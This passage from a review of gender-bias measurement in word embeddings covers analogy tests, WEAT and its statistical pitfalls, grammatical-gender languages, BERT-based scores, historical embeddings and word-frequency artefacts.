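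Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that the usual programs cannot give the unbiased answer to many analogy queries because they exclude the words in the query from the possible answers. For example, "man is to doctor as woman is to x" can never return "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the standard formula returned "doctor" for that query and "computer programmer" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x".

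When the formula can return words from the query, it tends to repeat one of them whatever the subject. It also returns "king" for "man is to king as woman is to x", and its accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The answer "doctor" is therefore weak evidence that the vectors are unbiased, just as "nurse" was weak evidence of bias.

The systematic version has a similar restriction, because a pair such as doctor–doctor has a difference vector of zero and gets a score of 0. Its results also depend on settings that have no correct value. For "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the original settings give "midwife". Changing the maximum distance from 1 to 0.8 gives "doctors", and changing it to 1.2 gives "woman". Increasing the vocabulary from 50,000 to 100,000 words gives "gynecologist", which the smaller vocabulary excluded because it is the 51,839th most frequent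 word.

Researchers' expectations can also influence which answers they report. Nissim and colleagues describe a study of racial bias in which the researchers accidentally entered their queries the wrong way round. The researchers searched further down the list of results and still found answers that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for.

The objection does not apply to the projections, which involve no excluded words and no search for a striking answer. The 29 stereotyped pairs are still examples of what the embedding contains, but they do not show how common stereotypes are in it, because the program selected the 150 pairs for being most nearly parallel to she − he. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings encode human biases and object only to using analogies to measure them.

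### The Word Embedding Association Test

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares sets of words. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures whether people respond faster when pairing, for example, female names with family words than with career words. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of response times.

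The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. If X and Y are occupations, A might be male words and B female words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size compares the scores of the two target sets:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across X and Y together)

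A permutation test like the one in the corpus studies assesses significance by regrouping the target words into two equal sets in every possible way. Caliskan and colleagues ran three gender tests, with eight words in each set, using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text.

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 0.001 |
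| Mathematics and arts | Male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 |

Male names were more associated with careers than female names were, and mathematics and science were more associated with male terms than the arts were. All three associations match stereotypes found in people.

Caliskan and colleagues also scored occupations one at a time, dividing each association score by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the gendered words. Across 50 occupations, these scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. For first names used by both genders, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with each name in the 1990 census who were women.

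### What the effect size leaves out

An invented example shows how the effect size is calculated. Set X contains "engineer" and "plumber", with association scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and set Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", with scores of −0.04 and −0.08. A positive score means a word is closer to the male words. The averages for X and Y are 0.08 and −0.06, a difference of 0.14. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation for the denominator, which is 0.084 for these four scores. The effect size is therefore 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.7.

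If every score were ten times smaller, so that "engineer" had 0.010 and "nurse" −0.004, the difference between the averages would shrink to 0.014 and the standard deviation to 0.0084, but the effect size would still be 1.7. If 0.20 were added to every original score instead, "nurse" would have 0.16 and "librarian" 0.12. All four occupations would then be closer to male words than to female words, but the effect size would still be 1.7.

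The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of scores separate, not how large the differences in cosine are. It also does not show whether "nurse" is closer to female words than to male ones. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) explain in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* that a large effect size can come from a strong association in one set, a strong dissociation in the other, or a mixture of the two. Researchers have to report each set's scores separately to show which of these occurred.

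Many researchers have nevertheless treated the effect size as a measure of the amount of bias. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) describes a larger effect size as more severe bias, once significance is taken into account, and *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) interprets a larger one as a sign of a more biased embedding. The invented test is a counterexample to both interpretations.

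The usual benchmarks for effect sizes do not apply to WEAT. In psychology, 0.8 counts as large, but the usual formula divides the difference between group means by the spread within each group and has no upper limit. WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words together, which grows with the difference between the sets, so the result cannot exceed 2. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is 1.94 for sixteen target words and 1.73 for four.

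Significance depends heavily on the number of words. There are only six ways to divide four words into two ordered pairs. In the invented test, the real grouping gives the largest difference of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with four words, so a test that small can never give a significant result. The lowest possible p-value is 1/20 with three words in each set and 1/12,870 with eight.

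These figures count the real grouping as one of the possibilities, as the prose description in Caliskan and colleagues does. Their formula, however, counts only differences strictly greater than the real one, which would give a p-value of 0 in the invented test. In practice, according to the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random regroupings, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value from the curve.

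Caliskan and colleagues warn that their effect sizes and p-values do not mean what they would in a psychological experiment, because the "subjects" are words, not people. A p-value of 0.001 for the career test means that a random division of the sixteen names would rarely separate them so well. It does not show how many people hold the stereotype, or whether the result would hold for vectors trained on other text, since the test does not resample the corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the vectors of words that rarely occur together are less reliable, and that the test does not account for this either.

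### Gendered words and occupations

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT systematically overstates bias, partly because the effect size can be at its maximum even when the differences are tiny. If each target set has one word and the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of words, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2.

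They used this to show how much the result can depend on the choice of gendered words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". Both effect sizes were 2, the maximum. They reported both results as highly significant, with a p-value of 0, but they counted only groupings that gave a strictly greater difference than the actual one. Two words allow only two groupings, so including the actual one gives a p-value of 0.5. The example is extreme, and using eight words in each set gives more protection. Still, it shows that an effect size of 2 can correspond to a difference in cosine similarity of 0.02, as it did for "masculine" and "feminine".

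The other reason is word frequency. The length of a skip-gram vector depends on how often the word occurs, and cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose "door" has a dot product of 1 with both "he" and "she", so it is equally associated with each in the text. If the vectors for "door", "he" and "she" have lengths 2, 5 and 4, the cosines are 0.10 with "he" and 0.125 with "she", and "door" appears more strongly associated with "she". Ethayarajh and colleagues expected little trouble from pairs such as man–woman, which have similar frequencies in most corpora, but the frequencies of "he" and "she" often differ.

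One proposed measure avoids dividing by the lengths of the gender words' vectors. It is the dot product of a word w's vector with the difference between the vectors of two gender words, x and y, after that difference is scaled to length 1. If skip-gram reached its targets exactly, the result would be proportional to log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]. This log ratio is the gender score from the corpus studies in the previous section, so researchers can compare the gender association in an embedding with the one its corpus predicts.

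The average strength of gender association for 68 stereotyped words was 0.253 in the Wikipedia corpus and 0.450 in an embedding trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047, and "architect" moved from slightly female to slightly male. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order association, since "nurse" shares neighbours with many other words that lean female. They had to assume values for two constants to put the corpus and embedding on the same scale, but a wrong scale would have changed the average for the random words too.

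Some names are poor gender markers because they have other meanings. An embedding has a single vector for each spelling, and the vectors for "May" and "Virginia" mostly reflect the month and the state, so Swinger and colleagues removed such names. They also note that researchers normally choose the word sets for WEAT, so groups they don't think of go untested.

The choice of occupations also matters. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.57 between the gender associations of 62 occupations and British employment figures, while Caliskan and colleagues found 0.90 for 50 American occupations. The two studies also used different gendered words, so the occupations may not explain the whole gap. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports a result equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68 for another list of American occupations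 in the Google News vectors. The 0.90 correlation therefore applies to one set of occupations and may not be typical of embeddings in general.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In German, *Sonne* ("sun") and *Frau* ("woman") both take the article *die* and the same adjective endings. They therefore often appear near the same words, and skip-gram gives them vectors that are more similar than their meanings. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) measured this effect in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*. They trained ten embeddings for each of four languages on film and television subtitles, then used a WEAT to measure how career and family words were associated with male and female words.

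| Language | WEAT difference before scaling | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 1.6 | below 0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| German | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 1.0 | above 0.3 |

The numbers are averages over the ten embeddings. English has the largest effect size, but the unscaled difference (the sum of the scores in one target set minus the sum in the other) is more than twice as large in German as in English. A ranking of these languages by bias would depend on which column the researcher chose. Dutch and Spanish have the same effect size, but only the Dutch result is significant.

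McCurdy and Serbetçi then replaced the career and family words with masculine and feminine nouns for objects. The effect size was 1.9 in both German and Spanish, close to the maximum. When they compared only masculine career words with masculine family words, the career–family difference disappeared in both languages. The difference remained among feminine words and was significant in German.

Reducing every word in the corpus to its dictionary form removes the gendered endings and articles. This cut the unscaled difference for masculine and feminine nouns from more than 2 to less than 0.2. The career–family difference also shrank in English and German. Some of the English drop may come from deleting evidence about people's gender, because the procedure turned "she" into "he".

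Other researchers have changed the word lists or the calculation instead. Puttick and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of languages other than English and describe several such changes:

- Some studies include both forms of a noun, such as the German *Freund* and *Freundin* ("friend").
- One Spanish study replaces *ciencia* ("science"), which is feminine, with the adjectives *científico* and *científica*.
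- Others compare masculine words only with masculine words and feminine words only with feminine ones.
- A Spanish study estimates a direction for grammatical gender from thousands of nouns and subtracts it from the gender direction.
- Several German and Dutch tests leave out ambiguous pronouns, such as *sie*, which can mean "she" or "they".

A literal translation of an English test can therefore end up measuring mostly grammar. Translation can also make the gender pairs unreliable. In one project covering eight languages besides English, the word for "husband" leaned female in every language, presumably because people mention husbands mainly when they write about wives.

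### Contextual embeddings

A contextual embedding gives a word a new vector in each sentence, so "nurse" has no single position to measure. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) examined ELMo, an early model of this kind. The study took 400 sentences containing a gendered word, swapped that word's gender, and calculated the difference between each occupation word's vectors in the two versions. Principal component analysis found two main directions, compared with one for static GloVe vectors. One direction seemed to reflect the gender of the surrounding words and the other the gender association of the occupation itself, so a cosine similarity from a single sentence can mix the two.

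One solution is to put the test words into simple sentences and apply WEAT to the sentence vectors. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* does this with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which uses frames such as "This is [word]." Another solution is to measure each occupation in many sentences. Puttick and colleagues describe a Swedish study that put nine occupations into 149 sentences each, like "The nurse is walking", and reported the spread of the scores.

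In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) measured bias using a model's predictions instead of cosine similarity. They used BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words. They hid the first word of "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to "he". They then hid "programmer" as well and recorded the probability of "he" again, to find how likely the word was when the profession was unknown. The association of "he" with "programmer" is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she".

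Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.1 when "programmer" is visible, and 0.4 and 0.2 when it is hidden. The association is log 1.5 for "he" and log 0.5 for "she", and the bias score is the difference, log 3, or 1.10. The calculation has the same form as the PMI score for a corpus, but uses a model's predictions instead of counts.

An ordinary WEAT on BERT vectors showed no significant gender association at the 1% level, whereas the prediction score showed one in all three gender tests. This difference is not visible from the effect sizes alone, since WEAT's 0.88 for science and arts was not significant but the prediction score's 0.85 for mathematics and arts was. Kurita and colleagues conclude that WEAT is a poor test for BERT, or that researchers need a better way to extract its vectors. However, many of the original names and gender terms made the prediction score's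 sentences ungrammatical, so they used "he", "she" and a few common nouns instead, and part of the improvement may come from this change of words.

### Occupation codes in a German survey

Statistical offices and survey researchers convert answers such as "teacher" into standard occupation codes, and embeddings can suggest the codes automatically. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether the gender of a German job title changes the suggestions. They used 39 titles that respondents to a 2019 telephone survey had given in both masculine and feminine forms, such as *Autor* and *Autorin* ("author"). Five embedding models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and IBM, compared each title with official descriptions of 1,286 occupations and returned the five codes with the highest cosine similarity.

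The masculine and feminine forms received different sets of codes for 54% to 82% of the titles, depending on the model and which parts of the official descriptions it used. For example, *Autor* and *Autorin* shared the first suggestion but differed in three of the five. The suggestions included composer and publishing manager for the masculine form, and editor and notary for the feminine form.

A pair counts as different if just one code out of five differs, and the study has no comparison group of titles that differ in something other than gender. Two spellings or synonyms for the same job might also receive different codes quite often, so the 54% to 82% cannot all be attributed to gender.

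In practice, it matters more whether the five suggestions include the code that professional coders chose. OpenAI's model included it most often, in about 62% of cases. Its largest gender gap was 18 percentage points, or seven of the 39 titles, with the code included for 72% of feminine titles and 54% of masculine ones. For MiniLM and the models from Google and Alibaba, the gaps were below 10 points and changed direction with the choice of descriptions, which Kononykhina and colleagues consider possible noise.

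## What embedding scores say about the text they were learned from

Many researchers train an embedding to learn how journalists or novelists write about women and men, and one training run covers every word in the corpus. Researchers who treat the resulting score as a finding about usage assume that it depends on what the writers wrote, but it also depends on the training program, the word lists and the frequency of each word.

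### Reporting bias and "male nurse"

The main argument for preferring embeddings to counts is that reporting bias makes "male nurse" more frequent than "female nurse", yet the Google News embedding still places "nurse" closer to "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues add that "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback", although nearly all quarterbacks in American football are men. Someone who relied on these counts would conclude that nursing is a more male job than playing quarterback. Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that embeddings may avoid reporting bias in some cases.

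This is a good argument against counting adjectives, but a weaker one against counting in general. A writer who leaves out "female" before "nurse" will often write "she" in the next clause. In Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male ones according to the PMI score, a purely first-order measure. The score's list of eight female words includes "female", but that word supplies only 3% of the list's occurrences in the 2021 Wikipedia, while "she", "her" and "hers" supply 86%, according to counts given by Valentini and colleagues.

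An embedding score gives each of the eight words in the same list equal weight because it averages their cosines, so "hers", with 5,706 occurrences, matters as much as "she", with 3.5 million. A count and an embedding score can therefore give different results for the same text for reasons unrelated to second-order association.

### Occupations and adjectives over a century

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* studied social history using nine skip-gram embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990. Other researchers had trained them on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. Each was trained only on text from its own decade, so a change in scores between decades could reflect a change in what people wrote.

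The study's measure is the relative norm difference. It averages the vectors of the male words to get a male vector m, and does the same for the female words to get f. For each word w in a list, such as a list of occupations, it then compares two straight-line distances:

relative norm difference = Σ ( ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖ )

A positive score means the words are closer to the female vector. In the two-number example from the start of the report, with every vector scaled to length 1, "nurse" is 0.765 from "he" and 0.142 from "she", which gives a score of about 0.62. Using cosine similarity instead of distance makes little difference, since the two versions correlate at more than 0.95 in most cases.

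The study first compared the scores with women's share of each occupation. In the Google News embedding, r² was 0.499, so a linear fit to 2015 employment explains about half the variation in the scores. The line also predicts scores near zero for occupations with equal numbers of women and men. The fit was weaker in the historical embeddings. The relationship was significant in every decade, but the lowest r² was 0.123.

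Comparing decades requires a given score to mean roughly the same thing in each. A single line fitted to all decades had an r² of 0.236, compared with 0.298 for a model with a separate term for each decade. The researchers considered these values similar enough for comparison. The average occupation score moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of the same occupations rose.

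Adjectives fitted less well. In surveys from 1977 and 1990, people had rated how strongly they associated words such as "headstrong" and "fickle" with men or women. For 230 of these adjectives, r² was at least 0.095 in each period, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. The study accepts that the embeddings capture such stereotypes "noisily", yet several of its best-known findings concern adjectives:

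- The largest shift in adjective scores between neighbouring decades came between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement.
- Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved towards women by 0.005 per decade after 1960. At that rate they would reach equality shortly after 2020.
- Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend.
- "Hysterical" was among the five most female adjectives in 1920 and outside the top hundred in 1990.

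The finding about "hysterical" is the least secure. The study warns against relying on individual rankings, and notes that "hysterical" is more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is in the Google News vectors, the opposite of what the historical trend would suggest.

Comparing embedding scores with employment gives only indirect evidence about usage, because a census does not record how books refer to women and men. In the web news discussed at the start of the report, for example, women's share of mentions of "manager" was far below their share of manager jobs, so an accurate measure of that text would match employment poorly. A close match can therefore show that a score contains real information about gender, but not that it measures the text correctly. To test that, researchers would need to compare the score with references to women and men that annotators had identified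 in the same corpus.

Employment does not fully explain the Google News scores. Crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female each job is, and their ratings had an r² of 0.655 with the scores, compared with 0.452 for employment in the same occupations. Where a job's score was more female than employment predicted, its stereotype rating usually was too (a correlation of 0.811). This supports the view that embeddings reflect stereotypes as well as employment, although it doesn't identify which sentences convey the stereotypes.

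In all nine decades, occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to the male words. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* calls this an additional bias against women. Part of it may instead come from male words being more frequent, and a later experiment on Wikipedia tested this possibility.

### Children's speech, television and the word "person"

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, looked for the same stereotypes in seven much smaller corpora, totalling more than 65 million words. Three contained speech: children talking to parents, parents talking to children, and adults on the telephone. The other four contained books and screen transcripts, with separate corpora for children and adults. They trained an embedding on each corpus with fastText, a successor to word2vec that also learns from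 parts of words. They then used WEAT to test whether women were more associated than men with home rather than work, arts rather than science, reading rather than mathematics, and good rather than bad.

The combined effect size was 0.57, clearly above zero, but the individual results were much less consistent. Only eight of the 28 tests had a p-value below 0.05, and four pointed in the opposite direction. The evidence for stereotypes across these corpora therefore comes mainly from pooling the results. It would not justify a claim about, for example, arts and science in children's television, where the effect was −0.44 and not significant.

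Charlesworth and colleagues also scored 82 occupations, and these scores correlated at 0.53 with American employment in 1998. The correlations for single corpora ranged from 0.21 to 0.78. For personality traits, the scores correlated at 0.50 with children's ratings of how masculine or feminine the traits were, and at 0.72 with adults' judgments. These two correlations are based on only 20 and 23 traits. Scores for individual words can be erratic in small corpora. For example, in 2.6 million words of children's speech, "sheriff" was among the six occupations scored as most female.

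Corpus size is less of a problem in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022), which uses embeddings from 850 billion words of English-language Google Books from 1800 to 1999. The researchers tracked 14 social groups, including women and men. They examined each group's associations with 14,000 words, 600 of them traits, so their results were not limited to a short list of expected stereotypes.

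Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether words for people in general are closer to words for men than to words for women. They used fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of web text and compiled 30 words for people, such as "somebody" and "humanity", 38 for women and 36 for men. The average cosine similarity between the words for people and the words for men was 0.017 higher than between the words for people and the words for women. This difference is 0.465 standard deviations of the scores, conventionally a medium effect.

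The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in words that describe people. The effect was 0.286 for 538 personality traits, 0.194 for a second list of 178 traits and 0.264 for 252 verbs. Women's words were closer to traits stereotypical of women than to those stereotypical of men, whereas men's words were about equally close to both. A WEAT score would not show this asymmetry because it subtracts one gender's associations from the other's.

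Bailey and colleagues obtained similar results with GloVe vectors, with biomedical text and after removing words that can serve as masculine generics, such as "he" and "man". The result is second-order, meaning that "person" shares more of its typical neighbours with "man" than with "woman". It does not show that writers who mention "a person" usually go on to call that person "he". A corpus study could test this by counting the pronouns that refer back to each "person".

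The results for traits also conflict. Bailey and colleagues found that traits were closer to men's words on average, but Charlesworth and colleagues found that 76% of their 170 traits were closer to women's words. Both teams connect their result to the idea that people treat men as the default human. Bailey and colleagues argue that men's words are closer to trait words because people in general are thought of as men. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that women are described more because they are the exception. Since the idea can explain either result, neither result is strong evidence for it. The studies also used different corpora and different lists of gendered words. Charlesworth and colleagues' female list is full of family words such as "mommy", "mama" and "grandma". Whether an average score is above or below zero may depend on such choices.

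### Embeddings compared with counts

If embeddings recover associations that counts miss, their scores might fit outside statistics better. Valentini and colleagues tested skip-gram, GloVe and PMI on the English Wikipedia of August 2014, using the same gendered words and ten-word window for all three. They correlated each method's scores with the percentage of women in a list of American occupations, and with the percentage among people with names that both genders use.

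| Score | Correlation for occupations | Correlation for names |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GloVe | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PMI | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The three methods perform about equally well. When Valentini and colleagues gave less weight to words with uncertain PMI scores, the correlation for occupations rose to 0.79 and the one for names fell to 0.75. They were not trying to rank the methods, and the differences are too small to support a ranking. But the result leaves much less reason to treat a good fit to employment as a special merit of embeddings, since a ratio of counts fits as well and is easier to interpret.

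PMI also made it easier to test individual words. To test the skip-gram scores, Valentini and colleagues shuffled the eight female and eight male words between the two lists. After correction for multiple tests, only the two most female occupations differed significantly from zero. Under the odds-ratio test for PMI, which uses the number of occurrences in the corpus, most occupations did. However, the shuffling test compares the result with other ways of dividing the sixteen words, while the odds-ratio test compares it with chance variation in the counts.

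Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, go further and argue that first-order measures are more accurate. Their main measure still uses a skip-gram model. An ordinary score compares the word vector for "nurse" with the word vector for "she", but theirs combines the word vector for "nurse" with the context vector for "she", which gives the model's estimate of how readily the two words occur together. They adjust this estimate for how readily each word occurs with others in general, then average it over the female words and subtract the average for the male ones, which produces a smoothed version of a count.

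They compared the measures on the 2017 English Wikipedia, using one set of 40 occupations with figures from the US Department of Labor and another of 96 with census figures. The table gives each measure's correlation with the share of women in each occupation. Positive PMI is PMI with negative values replaced by zero, and the second-order scores are differences in average cosine similarity.

| Model | Order of association | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
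|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI | Second | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Positive PMI | First | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| GloVe | Second | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | First | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Skip-gram | Second | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Skip-gram | First | 0.61 | 0.70 |

First-order scores fit better in five of the six comparisons. The exception is GloVe on the 40 occupations, although Rekabsaz and colleagues call the advantage consistent. Several of the gaps are also small. With 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.77. A direct test of the difference would be more precise than comparing such intervals, because both scores describe the same occupations. Even so, a gap of 0.04 is weak evidence in either direction.

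Rekabsaz and colleagues broke the second-order scores down into the contributions of individual neighbours. "Nurse" scored as female largely because of "midwife", "matron" and "nursing", which are also typical neighbours of the female words. For "CEO", the largest contributions on the male side included "businessman", "billionaire" and "banker". The researchers regard words such as "billionaire" as contamination because these words are not about gender.

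Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same mechanism as an advantage. Whether it is one depends on what the researcher wants to know. A study of the associations a program may pass on to its users should include the path through "billionaire", since the program has learned it. But a researcher asking whether a newspaper writes about female chief executives should leave that path out, because an article about a billionaire banker is not evidence either way.

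The two kinds of score also differ in strength, but studies disagree about which is stronger. Rekabsaz and colleagues found stronger female associations for "nurse" and "housekeeper" with their first-order measure than with cosine similarity. As the previous section described, Ethayarajh and colleagues found a far stronger female association for "nurse" in an embedding than in the counts underlying it. Each team had to rescale its scores before comparing them, and the two used different methods, so neither result settles whether embeddings generally exaggerate the associations in a text.

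Rekabsaz and colleagues state that their use of employment figures assumes the gender distribution in the text reflects the one in the world. Without that assumption, the higher correlations show that first-order scores predict American employment better, but the scores may not be better measures of the gender distribution in Wikipedia's text.

### Wikipedia in random order

In their later paper, Valentini and colleagues ran a more direct test that used no employment figures. They shuffled the 1.7 billion words of the 2021 English Wikipedia into random order. Shuffling removes the associations between words but keeps their frequencies, so any gender association that a score still shows must come from chance or from the method.

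Valentini and colleagues made five shuffled copies of the corpus, trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on each, and averaged the five scores for every word. Both embeddings had a male bias that grew with word frequency. The effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, which made up 5% of the vocabulary but probably included many ordinary occupation words. Among rare words, GloVe had a female bias and skip-gram a slight male one. PMI had a small male skew at all frequencies, with no clear trend.

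This is probably because a word's vector encodes its frequency as well as its contexts. "He" is more than three times as frequent as "she" in Wikipedia, so another frequent word may end up closer to "he" because both are frequent. Valentini and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but the result from shuffled text can't be explained by what people wrote about men and women in Wikipedia.

"Large" here refers to the average score in a group of words divided by the spread of scores in that group. This ratio does not measure the size of the shift in cosine terms, or how the shift compares with the female association of "nurse" in normal text. The experiment used one corpus, one pair of word lists and the programs' default settings. Valentini and colleagues expect the effect wherever the two lists differ in frequency, but its size could vary a good deal.

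The finding matters most for claims that depend on the zero point of the gender score. If frequent words score as male even when embeddings are trained on meaningless text, a male average for a list of common occupations is not enough to show that writers associate those occupations with men. The same problem affects the male offset in the decade-by-decade embeddings, since "he" outnumbered "she" in American books throughout the century.

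The same doubt applies to the trend in those embeddings. Twenge and colleagues found that the ratio of male to female pronouns in American books fell by more than half after the mid-1960s. Over much of the same period, the average occupation score moved towards zero. Some of that movement could come from the narrowing gap in pronoun frequency, even if the words around each pronoun had not changed. Women's employment also rose in those decades, so the match between employment and the scores does not distinguish a change in associations from a change in pronoun frequency. Retraining on shuffled text from each decade would show how much of the trend remains without any real associations.

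Word frequency is less likely to distort differences between occupations within one embedding. It might move both "nurse" and "engineer" towards the male side, but if the words are about equally common, it should move them by similar amounts and leave the gap between them largely unchanged. The correlations with employment are therefore unlikely to be mere artefacts of frequency, unless male-dominated jobs also tend to have more frequent names. WEAT is similarly protected when its two target sets match in frequency, because a shift that affects both sets equally cancels out.

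The result for "person" falls in between. Bailey and colleagues anticipated the problem and argued that less precise vectors for women's words would explain their finding only if the errors had a consistent direction, but the shuffled Wikipedia shows that errors can have one. Their better argument is that men's words were not significantly more frequent than women's in their web corpus. This is reassuring, but a non-significant difference between sets of 36 and 38 words does not prove equal frequency, especially when a few pronouns probably account for most of the occurrences.

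### From a score back to the documents

A researcher who finds a surprising count can read the passages that produced it. An embedding score is harder to trace to particular passages because every document in the corpus slightly affects the vectors. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* describes a way to estimate how much each document contributes to a WEAT score.

Deleting one document and retraining the embedding to see how the score changes would take far too long for a large corpus, and the result would be unreliable. Training starts from random numbers, so two embeddings trained on the same text give different scores, and this variation hides the effect of a single document.

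The study instead estimates the change for GloVe without retraining. It subtracts the document's word pairs from the corpus counts, then uses influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if some of its data changed. To make the calculation manageable, it holds the context vectors and constants fixed and changes only the word vectors. Only words in the WEAT lists need new vectors, and only if they occur near words in the deleted document. The study then recalculates the effect size.

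To check the estimates, the researchers removed whole sets of documents and retrained several embeddings without them. They used twenty years of *New York Times* articles and Simple English Wikipedia, and measured bias with one test of science and arts words and another unrelated to gender. The estimated and actual scores agreed closely in every case, with r² of at least 0.985. The estimates were too small when a removal reversed the direction of the bias, but they still ranked the sets correctly.

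In a GloVe embedding trained on *New York Times* articles, science words were closer to the male words than arts words were, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to this effect, 0.07% of the total, reversed it. Removing 10,000 articles, still less than 1%, reduced the effect in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the researchers had chosen the articles for their influence on GloVe. Removing random sets of articles seldom made a detectable difference.

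Many of the influential articles changed the score in the direction a reader would expect. Those that raised it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. Other effects are harder to explain, such as that of a guide to events on Long Island, which raised the score even though it announced an astronomy evening hosted by a women's science group.

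Some of the most influential articles contained synonyms of the test's science or arts words but none of the words themselves. This is direct evidence that second-order associations affect the score, and it explains why simple counts are a poor way to find the documents that produce it. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents selected by a count-based method lowered the effect by 4%, while removing the ten selected by the influence method lowered it by 40%.

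The researchers chose the articles for their power to change the score, so the reversal does not mean that the other 99.93% of the newspaper was free of the pattern. Many of the chosen articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Vectors for rare words are learned from less text, so a few articles can change them a lot, and WEAT gives them the same weight as common ones. An effect size that depends on such words is a poor summary of how a newspaper writes about women and science.

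### Rewriting the text and retraining

Researchers can also change the text in a known way and train a new embedding on the result. Rekabsaz and colleagues did this with Wikipedia by swapping the gendered words in its sentences to create new ones, such as "he is a nurse" from "she is a nurse". They added half of the new sentences to the original text to make one corpus, and all of them to make another.

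The gender scores of occupations shrank at each step. Rekabsaz and colleagues followed ten occupations that had started out clearly male or female, and all ten fell within the range the researchers counted as unbiased once all the swapped sentences had been added. Across the gender-neutral occupations, the first step changed the first-order scores by an average of 0.044 and the second-order scores by 0.037. The second step changed them by a further 0.016 and 0.012. Both kinds of score therefore respond to a real change in usage, as any measure of usage must.

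Shuffling destroys the associations but leaves "he" more frequent than "she", while adding a swapped copy of every sentence balances both the associations and the frequencies. A score that falls to zero after swapping might therefore have come from either source, and comparing the two experiments on the same corpus would help show which.

Rewriting text in gender-neutral terms can isolate the effect of a narrower habit, such as using "he" generically. If a researcher changed every generic "he" to "they" and left references to particular men alone, the difference between the old and new scores would show how much the generic uses had contributed. Removing "he" from the word list, as Bailey and colleagues did, is only a partial substitute because the vectors for other words were still trained on sentences that contain it. Generic uses are hard to identify for rewriting, however, and a crude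 rule can remove evidence about gender along with the grammatical forms it targets. When McCurdy and Serbetçi reduced words to their dictionary forms, for example, "she" became "he".

A contextual model can avoid some of these problems by examining one occurrence of a word at a time. *Crossing the Gender Binary*, a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, uses this approach to compare science fiction with general fiction. The model guesses the missing word in sentences where "man" has been hidden, so a reader can look up the passages behind a result, which a static embedding does not allow. The guesses also depend on what the model learned from other text, so the share of gender-neutral guesses in science fiction does not reflect the novels alone. But the same training also affects the guesses for general fiction, so the difference between the two shares is better evidence about the genres than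 either share by itself.

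## Testing coreference systems with paired sentences

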